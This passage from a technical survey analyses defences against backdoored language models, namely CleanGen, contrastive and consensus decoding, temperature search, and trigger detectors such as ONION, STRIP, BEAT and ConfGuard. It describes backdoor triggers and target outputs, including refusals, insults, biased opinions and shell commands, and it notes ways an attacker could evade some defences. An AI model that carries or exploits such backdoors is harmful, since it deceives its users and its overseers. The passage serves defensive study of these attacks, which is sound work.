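Li and colleagues chose α by experiment. Their paper contains no guarantee about what CleanGen stops, but a short derivation from the replacement rule gives one.

CleanGen keeps a token $x$ only if its score is below α, which means that

$$P^{\text{ref}}(x) > \frac{P(x)}{\alpha}$$

When the target model is nearly certain of the attacker's token, $P(x)$ is close to 1, so with α = 20 CleanGen keeps the token if the reference model gives it a probability of more than 5%. This can happen even when the reference model ranks five or more other tokens above it.

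The limit is lower when the target model is less certain. Under greedy decoding, a token with a probability of 0.5 is always chosen, and CleanGen keeps it if the reference model gives it a probability above 2.5%. An attacker who expects CleanGen could therefore benefit from a backdoor that makes the target model less confident in the attacker's chosen tokens.

When the system samples, we can also limit how often a token appears. Assume that both models sample at temperature 1. Let $R$ be the probability that the target model proposes a token that CleanGen replaces. A token $x$ can then reach the reply in two ways: the target model proposes it and CleanGen keeps it, or CleanGen replaces some other proposal and the reference model happens to supply $x$. (The reference model can also supply the very token that CleanGen has just discarded.) The output probability is

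$$Q(x) = P(x)\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[P(x) < \alpha P^{\text{ref}}(x)\right] + R\cdot P^{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first part is never more than $\alpha P^{\text{ref}}(x)$. Since $R$ is at most 1, the second part is never more than $P^{\text{ref}}(x)$. Therefore

$$Q(x) \le (\alpha + 1)\,P^{\text{ref}}(x)$$

With α = 20, a token can be at most 21 times as likely as it would be if the reference model wrote it. This limit applies at every position, so a text of $n$ tokens can be at most $(\alpha+1)^n$ times as likely. The prediction horizon doesn't change these limits, provided CleanGen discards everything after a suspicious token.

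| α | Reference probability needed if the target gives 1.0 | If the target gives 0.5 | Largest factor for one token | Largest factor for five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 6 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 11 | 161,051 |
| 20 | 5% | 2.5% | 21 | 4.1 million |
| 50 | 2% | 1% | 51 | 345 million |

If the reference model gives a strange five-token command a probability of one in a trillion, then with α = 20 the command appears in at most about four replies per million, however strongly the backdoor favours it. If the probability is one in a thousand instead, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. At this α, the limit is useful only when the reference model gives the attacker's tokens a geometric mean probability below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

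The derivation uses only the two models' probabilities, so it holds whether the attacker poisoned the training data or edited the weights. But it depends on the reference model being free of the backdoor. If the reference model has inherited it, $P^{\text{ref}}$ is high for the text the defender wants to stop.

CleanGen often does better than the limit, but its behavior changes abruptly at the threshold. Suppose the target model gives `print` a probability of 0.90 and `return` 0.10. If the reference model gives `print` 0.045, the score reaches the threshold of 20, so CleanGen replaces `print` when the target model picks it, and `print` appears in the reply only about 4% of the time. If the reference model gives `print` 0.046 instead, the score is 19.6, so CleanGen keeps the token and `print` appears 90% of the time.

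### Refusals

The text most likely to get through is therefore text that a clean model might also write, such as refusals. An attacker could use refusals to make an assistant useless whenever a customer mentions a certain topic.

Min and colleagues trained backdoors with five kinds of trigger, each in two versions, which allows a direct comparison. One version made the model output "You are stupid!" and the other made it output an apology and a statement that, as an AI assistant, it could not follow the instruction.

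| Trigger | Insult, no defence | Insult, CleanGen | Refusal, no defence | Refusal, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "BadMagic" | 65.0% | 0% | 94.5% | 11.0% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 13.8% | 0% | 99.0% | 67.0% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 5.1% | 0% | 54.9% | 45.5% |
| Any one of the three | 18.6% | 0% | 89.9% | 55.5% |
| All three together | 63.3% | 0% | 82.2% | 53.5% |

CleanGen stopped every insult but left more than 45% of the refusals in four of the five cases. Some of the insult attacks were weak to begin with, but the attacks with "BadMagic" and with all three triggers were not, and CleanGen reduced both to zero. The insult and refusal attacks use the same triggers, so the attacker's text most likely explains the difference.

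Invented probabilities show how this could happen with α = 20.

| Attacker's text | Token | Target model | Reference model | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | `I` | 0.99 | 0.08 | 12.4 | Stays |
| Refusal | `'m` | 0.99 | 0.25 | 4.0 | Stays |
| Refusal | `sorry` | 0.99 | 0.30 | 3.3 | Stays |
| Insult | `You` | 0.99 | 0.06 | 16.5 | Stays |
| Insult | `are` | 0.99 | 0.15 | 6.6 | Stays |
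| Insult | `stupid` | 0.99 | 0.00002 | 49,500 | Replaced |

Many helpful answers also begin with "I". Once a reply contains "I'm sorry", a clean chat model assigns a high probability to the rest of the refusal. The insult contains a word that a clean assistant almost never uses, so CleanGen detects it even after missing the first two tokens.

The attacker's target text can't explain all the variation in ASR, which ranges from 11% to 67% for the same refusal. The reference model also receives the trigger, and an odd phrase such as "Discussing OpenAI" before an unrelated question may make a refusal more probable even in a clean model, though Min and colleagues did not test this.

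*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports high ASRs with CleanGen. On two data-poisoning attacks, VPI and SleeperAgent, the ASR was between 86% and 88% without a defence. CleanGen reduced it to 35% and 37% on a Llama 2 chat model, but only to 49% and 64% on Llama 3.1. An unsuitable reference model or plausible attacker text could explain these figures. Either way, a defender should not expect the near-zero ASRs of the original experiments on every model and attack.

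### Slanted opinions

The limit gives little protection against slanted opinions either, because a clean model can write a critical paragraph about a politician, and each word may be quite probable in context. In tests, however, CleanGen has suppressed such opinions well.

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made a Llama 2 chat model speak negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Another language model rated how negative the replies were, from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13. The most negative backdoored model scored 0.61 without a defence and 0.14 with CleanGen. The average with CleanGen was 0.13 or 0.14 for each attack method, practically the same as for the clean model. The highest score with CleanGen was 0.19, for a backdoor about Biden that had scored 0.33 without a defence.

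Refusals and opinions probably differ because refusals are shorter and less varied. A refusal follows a standard pattern, so once a few of its tokens get through, the model is likely to complete it. A hostile paragraph contains many points at which the backdoored model is likely to choose an unusually harsh word. CleanGen can replace some of these words with neutral ones, and the model then continues from more neutral text.

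The test also favoured CleanGen because the reference was the clean model from which Das and colleagues had made the backdoored ones. Any large difference between the reference and a backdoored model therefore came from the attacker's training. General ability did not suffer. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed between 0.44 and 0.48, compared with 0.46 for the clean model. But a defender who had such a reference model could use it instead of the target. CleanGen is worth using only when the target has abilities that the reference lacks, and then the two models will also differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

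An average score can hide a few strongly slanted replies. These backdoors were also designed to produce open hostility. An attacker who wanted only a slight preference for one company could choose wording that is also fairly probable under a clean model, and the results for hostile opinions do not show that CleanGen would stop such an attack.

### Setting α

Li and colleagues tested four values of α and concluded that CleanGen is insensitive to the choice.

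| Attack | ASR at α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 20 | α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI, negative about Biden | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| VPI, Python line | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPoison, McDonald's | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chat Backdoor, multi-turn | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chat Backdoor, single-turn | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

The MT-Bench scores changed little and in no consistent direction. As α rose from 5 to 50, the score fell from 5.39 to 5.04 for the model with the Python backdoor and rose from 6.06 to 6.29 for the model with the multi-turn Chat Backdoor.

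The ASRs look flat because of the attacks tested. Raising α from 5 to 50 changes the outcome only for tokens that score between those values. For a token the target model is nearly certain of, that means a reference probability between 2% and 20%. The word "pwned" in a program, or "McDonald's" in an answer about polygons, is far less probable than that in a clean model, so CleanGen replaces it at all four settings. In the Chat Backdoor tests, the reference model's training on harmless replies probably made the opening of a harmful answer similarly improbable. The ASR rises with α for only two attacks, from 0% to 2% for the multi-turn Chat Backdoor and from 1% to 4% for the Biden attack, which has the least predictable wording. Both increases are small enough to be chance.

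Refusals could behave differently. In the invented example above, the first token of the refusal scored 12.4, so CleanGen would replace it at α = 10 but not at α = 20. Li and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. Lowering α from 20 to 10, however, would make CleanGen also replace every ordinary token with a score between 10 and 20. As α falls, more of the reply comes from the reference model, and the defender gains less from using the target model.

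On a sample of ordinary requests, the share of tokens with a suspicion score of at least 5, 10 or 20 is roughly the share that the defence would replace with α set to that value. If a specialised model needs a very high α to keep its replies intact, the reference model is probably too weak for the task.

The protection is harder to estimate, but the defender can check specific texts without knowing any trigger. They can append the most damaging outputs, such as a refusal, a product recommendation or a shell command, to ordinary prompts and compute the reference model's probability for each output token. If all the probabilities for an output are above 1/α, CleanGen would keep the whole text even if the target model were certain of it, so the defender needs another way to stop that output. If some are far below 1/α, CleanGen would interrupt that wording, though an attacker might choose a more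 ordinary one.

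## Decoding defences that use no second model

A defender without a trustworthy reference model can still look for conditions under which the suspect model behaves better, such as by comparing its last layer with an earlier one, changing the temperature, or shortening the prompt. These methods all rely on weights an attacker may have tampered with, so each depends on an assumption about where the backdoor is weak.

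### Decayed contrastive decoding

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and an output head converts the last layer's result into next-token probabilities. Applying the same head to an earlier layer's result gives a rougher prediction. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses these earlier predictions in a defence called decayed contrastive decoding. The defence reads the earlier layers' results without changing them, unlike clamping internal features.

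Their attack splits the trigger across two user messages, for example "bb" in one and "cf" in another. The model refuses to answer only when both parts are present, and it always uses the same sentence to refuse.

The defence rests on a conjecture that an intermediate layer neutralises the poison in the final output. At each position $t$, it compares the final layer's distribution $q_N$ with those of candidate layers among the last eight. It picks the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and gives each token $x$ the score

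$$F_t(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)\,E(t)} \quad \text{if } q_N(x) \ge E(t)\cdot\max_w q_M(w)$$

and minus infinity otherwise. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. $E(t)$ is an exponential decay with rate 1, or $e^{-t}$. Tong and colleagues added it because the plain contrast damaged ordinary replies. They wanted a strong contrast for the first few tokens and almost none later, when the reply should already be on a harmless course.

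The printed formula does not make the contrast fade as described. $E(t)$ is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the contrast stays at full strength throughout. The decay only loosens the condition on the right, which admits more and more unlikely tokens. Multiplying $\log q_M(x)$ by $E(t)$ instead would make the contrast fade.

The contrast also works in the wrong direction when the backdoor is weaker in the intermediate layer than in the final layer. Suppose the attacker's refusal starts with "As" and a helpful answer starts with "The". The final layer gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the intermediate layer gives them 0.40 and 0.60. Dividing the final layer's probabilities by the intermediate layer's gives 2.25 and 0.17, so after normalisation the contrast raises the probability of "As" from 90% to 93%. At the first position, the condition on the right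 also excludes "The".

Under this formula, the contrast suppresses the attacker's token only if that token's lead is larger in the intermediate layer than in the final one. Tong and colleagues come close to saying this when they warn that a layer may be too shallow to have produced the backdoor output. But *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit a model's reasoning, explains the method by the opposite premise, that the backdoor is strongest in the final layers. The published code may differ from the formula, so a defender should check what it computes before relying on either explanation.

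The experiments showed large reductions. The table averages results across models trained with 5%, 10% and 20% poisoned data. ONION, included for comparison, deletes prompt words that a small language model marks as out of place.

| Model | Trigger | ASR without defence | ASR with ONION | ASR with decayed contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Rare tokens | 98.2% | 1.6% | 18.1% |
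| Mistral 7B | Names before messages | 92.8% | 53.2% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Optimised strings | 91.0% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rare tokens | 87.9% | 34.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Names before messages | 74.9% | 50.7% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Optimised strings | 77.7% | 28.5% | 14.5% |

The 18 separate tests gave results from 0.35% to 31.52%. ONION did better in six, mostly on Mistral with nonsense triggers. The contrast does clearly better when the trigger is an ordinary name, which is hard to filter out because it looks normal.

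All 18 tests used the same refusal sentence, which starts at the first token. If the contrast fades as intended, its weight is about 5% by position 3 and below 1% by position 5. The defence would then have almost no effect on a backdoor that inserts a line of code after a hundred normal tokens. Tong and colleagues did not test such an attack. They acknowledge some loss of quality on MT-Bench, which they consider acceptable.

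### Temperature search

A defender can also try several temperatures and keep the one at which the backdoor appears least often. Li and colleagues include this method in their BackdoorLLM benchmark and search temperatures from 0 to 3. The method can work only if the backdoor is sensitive to temperature.

Suppose only two tokens can come next. The table shows how temperature affects the probability of an attacker's token that the trigger has made nearly certain, and of a correct token in an ordinary answer.

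| Temperature | Attacker's token | Correct token in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 81.2% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 67.5% |

Tripling the temperature lowers the probability of the attacker's token by nine percentage points and that of the ordinary answer by more than twenty. A real vocabulary has many more tokens, and at T = 3 their combined probability can exceed that of even a nearly certain token, but ordinary text then breaks down for the same reason. Truncation does not help either, because top-p sampling with p = 0.95, applied to the distribution at T = 1, would leave the attacker's token as the only candidate.

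Temperature matters more when the backdoor is weak. If the attacker's token has a probability of 0.40 and a harmless one has 0.60, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of the attacker's token to 0.31, and greedy decoding always picks the harmless token.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found this dependence on strength in models that describe what code does. With 0.05% of the training data poisoned, raising the temperature nearly halved the ASR of CodeT5 for two types of trigger. With 0.5% or 5% poisoned, the ASR stayed above 94% and changed by less than one percentage point between temperatures of 0 and 1.2. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that backdoors in multimodal reasoning models also remained active at all five temperatures tested, from 0.3 to 1.2.

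Obidov and Guo (2026) ran the broadest test in *LoRAScan*, using 75 backdoored adapters on five language models. For backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests, temperature search only lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 86.7% to 86.4%. ASR stayed at 100% for backdoors that produced refusals and at 99.9% or 100% for those that produced negative phrases.

CleanGen also did badly in this test, with average ASRs of about 90% for negative phrases and 89% for refusals. Min and colleagues found that it stopped every insult on Llama 2, so the difference may come from the reference model or the settings. Obidov and Guo were also comparing these methods with their own detector.

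*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tries six temperatures between 0.1 and 3.0 and reports the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) for each attack. Choosing the temperature this way requires triggered prompts, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot supply, so the reported ASRs are a best case for the defence.

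A temperature chosen for security may also work poorly for the task. Obidov and Guo cite *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) as the source of the method. That general comparison of decoding methods found that their performance depends heavily on the task.

### Semantic Consensus Decoding

Changing the prompt is more promising if the defender can separate the trigger from what the user needs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*. Their attacks make a model add a hidden register that captures the circuit's input and could leak it. The circuit still passes its functional tests, and nobody can patch it once the chip is made.

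The defence assumes that attackers put triggers in wording that does not affect the circuit's function. In the prompt "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean", the functional part is "8-bit synchronous counter". Yang and colleagues argue that functional triggers are risky for an attacker because changes to the circuit's behaviour may fail a test. A particular combination of functions may also be so rare that users never request it.

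A small model with 0.6 billion parameters first extracts the functional requirements. The suspect model then runs twice for every new token, once with the full request and once with the extracted version. Each run produces logits, the raw scores that a softmax converts into probabilities. The defence combines the two sets as

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i} - \ell_{\text{key},i})^2}$$

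where $\ell_{\text{full}}$ comes from the full request, $\ell_{\text{key}}$ from the extracted one, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The default β is 1.5. If the two runs agree, $D$ is zero and the full request decides the token. At $D$ = 1, only 22% of the difference between them remains, and at $D$ = 2 only 5%.

Yang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the attacker's influence. If the trigger shifts the logits by an amount equal to $D$, the shift that survives is at most $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25 with the default β. A larger shift increases $D$, which strengthens the suppression.

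This limit doesn't hold for a backdoor that changes only a few logits, because $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger raises one logit by 10, $D$ is only about 0.03. That leaves 9.5 of the 10 points in place, enough to multiply the token's odds by nearly 14,000. The defence stopped most of the backdoors in the experiments, so they probably changed many logits at once, but an attacker who knew the formula could train a backdoor to change only a few.

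The table shows the results on VerilogEval, a set of 156 design tasks, averaged over three attacks. Pass@1 is the share of tasks for which the first program passes all functional tests.

| Model | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Pass@1 without defence | Pass@1 with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 3.1% | 35.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 86.5% | 0% | 41.9% | 42.5% |
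| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 92.1% | 3.4% | 45.9% | 44.7% |

By comparison, when GPT-5 paraphrased the requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 23.9%. Paraphrasing can turn the trigger "security" into "secure" or "safe", which may still activate the backdoor. On ResBench, whose 56 tasks are more complex, Yang and colleagues report an average ASR with their defence of 1.39% in one place and 2.57% in another.

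The loss in code quality looks small, at most about one percentage point in this table. The gain for CodeLlama is doubtful because its printed percentages with the defence cannot come from 156 tasks. They fit subsets of 132 and 84 tasks, which may have been easier. More importantly, all these Pass@1 figures come from prompts that contain a trigger, so they do not measure how much the defence reduces code quality on ordinary requests.

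That cost depends on the extractor. Two engineers checked 100 of its extractions and judged 80 complete, 17 partly flawed and three failures. To test the effect of losing too much information, Yang and colleagues replaced the extracted requirements with only the circuit's name and a list of its inputs and outputs. The ASR on Qwen2.5-Coder fell to zero, but Pass@1 also fell, from 45.9% to 17.1%.

The right β also varies between models. At β = 0.5, DeepSeek-Coder already had an ASR of zero, while CodeLlama's was still 87.6%. A defender who has no triggered prompts can measure the effect of β on code quality but not on the backdoor.

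The assumption fails if the trigger is part of the function. Yang and colleagues give the example of a request to handle the case where an input equals a particular value. The extractor would keep that condition, so both runs would contain the trigger and there would be little difference for the defence to suppress. They acknowledge this and recommend further checks on the generated circuit. Outside chip design, the trigger in the Python backdoor of Yan and colleagues is the request for Python itself, so no extractor could remove it and still describe the task.

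### Access, computation and assumptions

To apply Yang and colleagues' formula, a defender needs every logit from both runs and control over the next token, though they describe the defender as having only an inference interface. Temperature is the only setting in the table that an ordinary customer might be able to change.

| Method | Access | Extra computation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decayed contrastive decoding | Weights and internal states | Output head applied to several layers at each step | The contrast between layers weakens the attacker's tokens |
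| Temperature search | Temperature setting, plus triggered prompts to choose it | Test replies at each temperature, then none | The backdoor is weak enough for temperature to matter |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | All logits and control of decoding | One extraction of 50 to 200 milliseconds, then two model runs per token | The trigger lies outside the functional requirements |
| CleanGen | The target's proposed tokens and their probabilities, plus a reference model with the same tokenizer | About 1.3 times the generation time in the original tests, plus memory for the second model | The reference model lacks the backdoor and gives the attacker's text a low probability |

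## Detecting triggered inputs and measuring the false acceptance rate

The defences described so far try to keep the attacker's text out of a reply. A detector only decides whether an input contains a trigger. If it finds one, the system refuses the input, or stops the reply if it has already begun. Otherwise, the target model answers as it normally would. A missed trigger lets the backdoor act, while a false alarm leaves an ordinary user without an answer, so a defender has to measure both errors.

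### Two error rates with several names

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of poisoned samples that the detector passes as clean. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean samples that it flags as poisoned. *STRIP* (2019), which introduced one of the best-known detectors, describes FAR as the security concern and notes that a slightly higher FRR is usually acceptable if it keeps FAR low.

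Many papers report true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) instead. If a "positive" is an input flagged as poisoned, the conversion is

$$\text{FAR} = 1 - \text{TPR}, \qquad \text{FRR} = \text{FPR}$$

Obidov, Guo and colleagues use an attack rejection rate (1 − FAR) and a benign pass rate (1 − FRR). The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on which class counts as positive. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) treat a genuine sample as positive, so their "false positive rate" on poisoned samples is the FAR and their "false negative rate" on clean samples is the FRR.

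### Which samples a paper counts

Two papers can use the same formula for FAR but measure different things, because they apply it to different samples. The plain definition covers every input that contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues, who developed ConfGuard, count a sample as backdoored only if the model's output contains the attacker's whole target text. *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense* (2022) calculates both FAR and FRR using only samples that the model assigns to the "protect label", the class the defender wants to guard.

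Suppose testers send 1,000 triggered inputs and the backdoor fires on 900 of them. The detector flags 880 of those 900 and 10 of the other 100. Over all triggered inputs, the false acceptance rate (FAR) is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%. Over only the inputs on which the backdoor fired, it is 20 out of 900, or 2.2%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared one paper's 11% with another's 2.2% would wrongly conclude that the second paper's detector was better.

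Some papers also measure errors on training examples instead of new inputs, although a model may respond differently to examples it has already seen. When Wang and colleagues ran ConfGuard on a Llama model trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the average FRR was 2.2% on training examples and 7.8% on test questions. The test figure is the better guide to what users would experience.

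### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The usual way to set the threshold and measure the errors is as follows:

1. Compute the scores of a set of clean inputs.
2. Choose a target FRR, such as 5%, and set the threshold so that about 5% of these scores are at or above it.
3. Keep the threshold fixed and compute the scores of other clean inputs, to check the FRR.
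4. Compute the scores of triggered inputs. The share that does not exceed the threshold is the FAR.

Only the last step, measuring the false acceptance rate, requires triggered inputs, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can control the false rejection rate but cannot measure the false acceptance rate for the attacker's actual trigger.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, followed this procedure with the UNMASK detector. Masked diffusion models start with an entirely blank answer and fill in several tokens at a time, in any order. To target an FRR of 5%, they set the threshold at the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts. On unpoisoned models and 50 other clean prompts, they measured an FRR between 5.2% and 7.6% in eight settings.

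Such an overshoot is likely when the calibration set is small. If a new clean prompt comes from the same source as the 50 calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible ranks, so it exceeds the third-highest calibration score with probability 3/51, or 5.9%. This is an average over many calibrations, and a single set of 50 prompts can easily produce a threshold with a true FRR anywhere from about 1% to 14%. With 1,000 prompts, the range narrows to roughly 3.7% to 6.4% if real requests resemble the calibration prompts.

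Papers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a high FAR at the chosen threshold. In one of Wang, Lin and colleagues' comparisons, an adapted version of ConfGuard had an AUROC of 0.946 but caught only 50% of triggered inputs at an FRR of 5%.

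### What the rates mean for a million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 contain the trigger. Its detector has a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 10%, and the attack succeeds on 95% of the triggered inputs that get through.

| | Clean requests | Triggered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 999,900 | 100 |
| Flagged | 49,995 | 90 |
| Passed | 949,905 | 10 |
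| Successful attacks | – | 9 or 10 |

The detector stops 90% of the attacks, but only about one flag in 560 is correct. The FRR would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the flags to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low would take more than 30,000 clean test prompts with no false alarms. When triggers are rare, even a small FRR can therefore make automatic refusal impractical.

The calculation also assumes that the ASR is the same for missed inputs as for all triggered inputs. In the earlier example with 1,000 triggered inputs, multiplying the FAR of 11% by the ASR of 90% predicts 99 successful attacks. There were only 20, because the backdoor had not fired on most of the missed inputs. A defender who can inspect the outputs should instead count the attacks that get past detection and succeed.

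Small test sets give imprecise estimates of the false acceptance rate (FAR). If a detector misses none of 100 triggered samples, its true FAR could still be about 3%, because a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance of catching all 100. With no misses in 1,000 samples, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

Even a very large test gives little evidence about triggers it does not include. Wang, Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor that inserted chosen content whenever the prompt began with "sudo", and UNMASK caught all 100 triggered inputs at an FRR of 5%. They then retrained the backdoor, keeping the model and the attacker's goal the same but changing the trigger to "beautiful butterfly gone". UNMASK caught only 61% of the triggered inputs, so the FAR rose from 0% to 39%.

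### Odd words in the prompt

ONION, a detector from 2021, looks for words that do not fit the rest of the prompt. It measures fit by perplexity, the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a language model gives to each token, so unusual text has a higher perplexity. *MSDT* (2022) gives ONION's score for word $i$ as

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without the word. Suppose "The film was cf wonderful" has a perplexity of 400. Without "cf" the perplexity falls to 60, so "cf" scores 340. Without "film" it rises to 420, so "film" scores −20. (The numbers are invented.) ONION deletes words whose score exceeds a threshold, but *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) turns it into a detector by flagging inputs in which deleting a token changes the perplexity greatly.

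ONION uses the small language model GPT-2 and doesn't query the target model, so it takes little compute and works with any hosted service. But it only measures how odd each word is, so it may give a rare drug name a high score and miss a trigger that consists of a normal sentence or a writing style.

UNMASK masks each prompt token in turn and measures how much the model's predictions for the answer change. It also measures whether the surrounding words make the masked token more or less probable. A token's score is its influence on the answer multiplied by its independence from its context, so a rare word that does not control the answer, or an important word that fits its context, should score low.

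Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught an average of 99.3% of triggered inputs at a false rejection rate of 5%. The best of seven older methods that Wang, Lin and colleagues adapted for comparison caught 54.8%, and ONION caught 12% to 59%, depending on the setting. UNMASK relies on masked diffusion models' ability to predict a missing token from the text on both sides, so it does not transfer directly to ordinary language models, which predict from left to right.

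### Outputs that resist perturbation

STRIP changes the input and checks whether the output changes too. It makes several altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and computes the entropy of the predictions:

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the probability of class $i$ for copy $n$, and $M$ is the number of classes. STRIP averages the entropy over the copies. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.97, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) explains that predictions for a sentence with a trigger should vary less when the rest of the sentence changes. A low average entropy is therefore suspicious.

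*RAP* (2021) uses one tuned perturbation instead of many random ones. The defender picks a rare word, such as "cf", and tunes it so that adding it to a clean input clearly lowers the probability of the protected class. If adding the word to an input under test hardly changes that probability, the input may contain a trigger that keeps the prediction fixed. The tuning requires access to the model's parameters.

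The RAP experiments compared all three older detectors on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. Each detector's threshold was set to give a fixed false rejection rate (FRR) on training samples, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) was then measured on test samples.

| Trigger | Target FRR | FAR with STRIP | FAR with ONION | FAR with RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
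| Rare word | 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Rare word | 5% | 0.2% | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| Whole sentence | 1% | 27.8% | 99.2% | 1.4% |
| Whole sentence | 5% | 18.3% | 79.2% | 0.8% |

The false rejection rate (FRR) on test samples stayed between 0.7% and 1.1% throughout, close to the 1% target. ONION failed to detect the sentence trigger because no single word stood out. RAP worked well on both triggers, but it needs a class to protect, which a chatbot writing free text doesn't have.

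STRIP is also hard to adapt to text generation. Wang, Lin and colleagues tried this by replacing half of the prompt's tokens in each of 50 copies and computing the entropy of the first five answer positions. In the eight tests with "sudo" as the trigger, the method caught between 0% and 7% of triggered inputs at an FRR of 5%, no better than chance. One likely reason is that replacing half the tokens also removes a one-word trigger from about half the copies.

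### A harmful question as a probe

BEAT, the detector in *Probe before You Talk* (2025), targets backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. It joins the user's input to a harmful question that the model normally refuses and measures how much the input changes the probability of refusal. An ordinary input should change that probability little, but one containing a trigger should lower it sharply, even though the user's request may look harmless.

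BEAT does not need the model's weights or a second model. *Probe before You Talk* tests BEAT on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo with eight attacks, three using supervised fine-tuning and five using reinforcement learning from human feedback. The average AUROC exceeded 99.6%. It was above 96% for jailbreak prompts, in which an attacker bypasses an ordinary model's safety training by adding the same text to many harmful requests.

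BEAT measures a change in refusals, so it has little to detect when a trigger has some other effect. For example, if the trigger makes the model refuse harmless requests, adding it to a harmful question changes nothing, because the model would refuse that question anyway.

### A run of near-certain tokens

ConfGuard checks the model's reply as it is generated. It counts consecutive tokens whose top-1 probability exceeds 0.99, resets the count to zero at any less certain token, and stops the reply when the count exceeds 10. Wang and colleagues expect a backdoor's fixed target output to produce such a run, while ordinary text has points where several continuations are plausible.

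The experiments tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Each of the five attacks used rare words, a sentence structure or one of three writing styles as its trigger. In the main experiments, the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, and the target output was a shell command that downloads and runs a script. The table shows the Llama model's results, averaged over the five attacks.

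| Dataset | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| SIQA, questions about social situations | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| UltraChat, general conversation | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.0% | 7.8% |

These FARs cover only samples whose output contained the whole target. The FRR varied more than the table shows, reaching an average of 18.6% for a Qwen model on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had been trained on this or similar data, which made its predictions unusually confident. ConfGuard increased the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

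ConfGuard stops a reply only after a run of 11 near-certain tokens, so it could miss a target of 10 tokens or fewer, such as a short insult or the line `print("pwned!")`, unless the tokens around it are also nearly certain. Longer replies give harmless text more chances to produce such a run. Wang and colleagues generated at most 50 tokens per reply. If each stretch of 50 tokens independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, ConfGuard would stop about 40% of clean 500-token replies.

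### Activation spikes in adapters

LoRAScan, the detector that Obidov, Guo and colleagues developed, works on a narrower problem. The defender has a trusted base model but adds an adapter from an unknown source. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ of the base model unchanged and adds a small correction to its output:

$$y = W_0h + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAh$$

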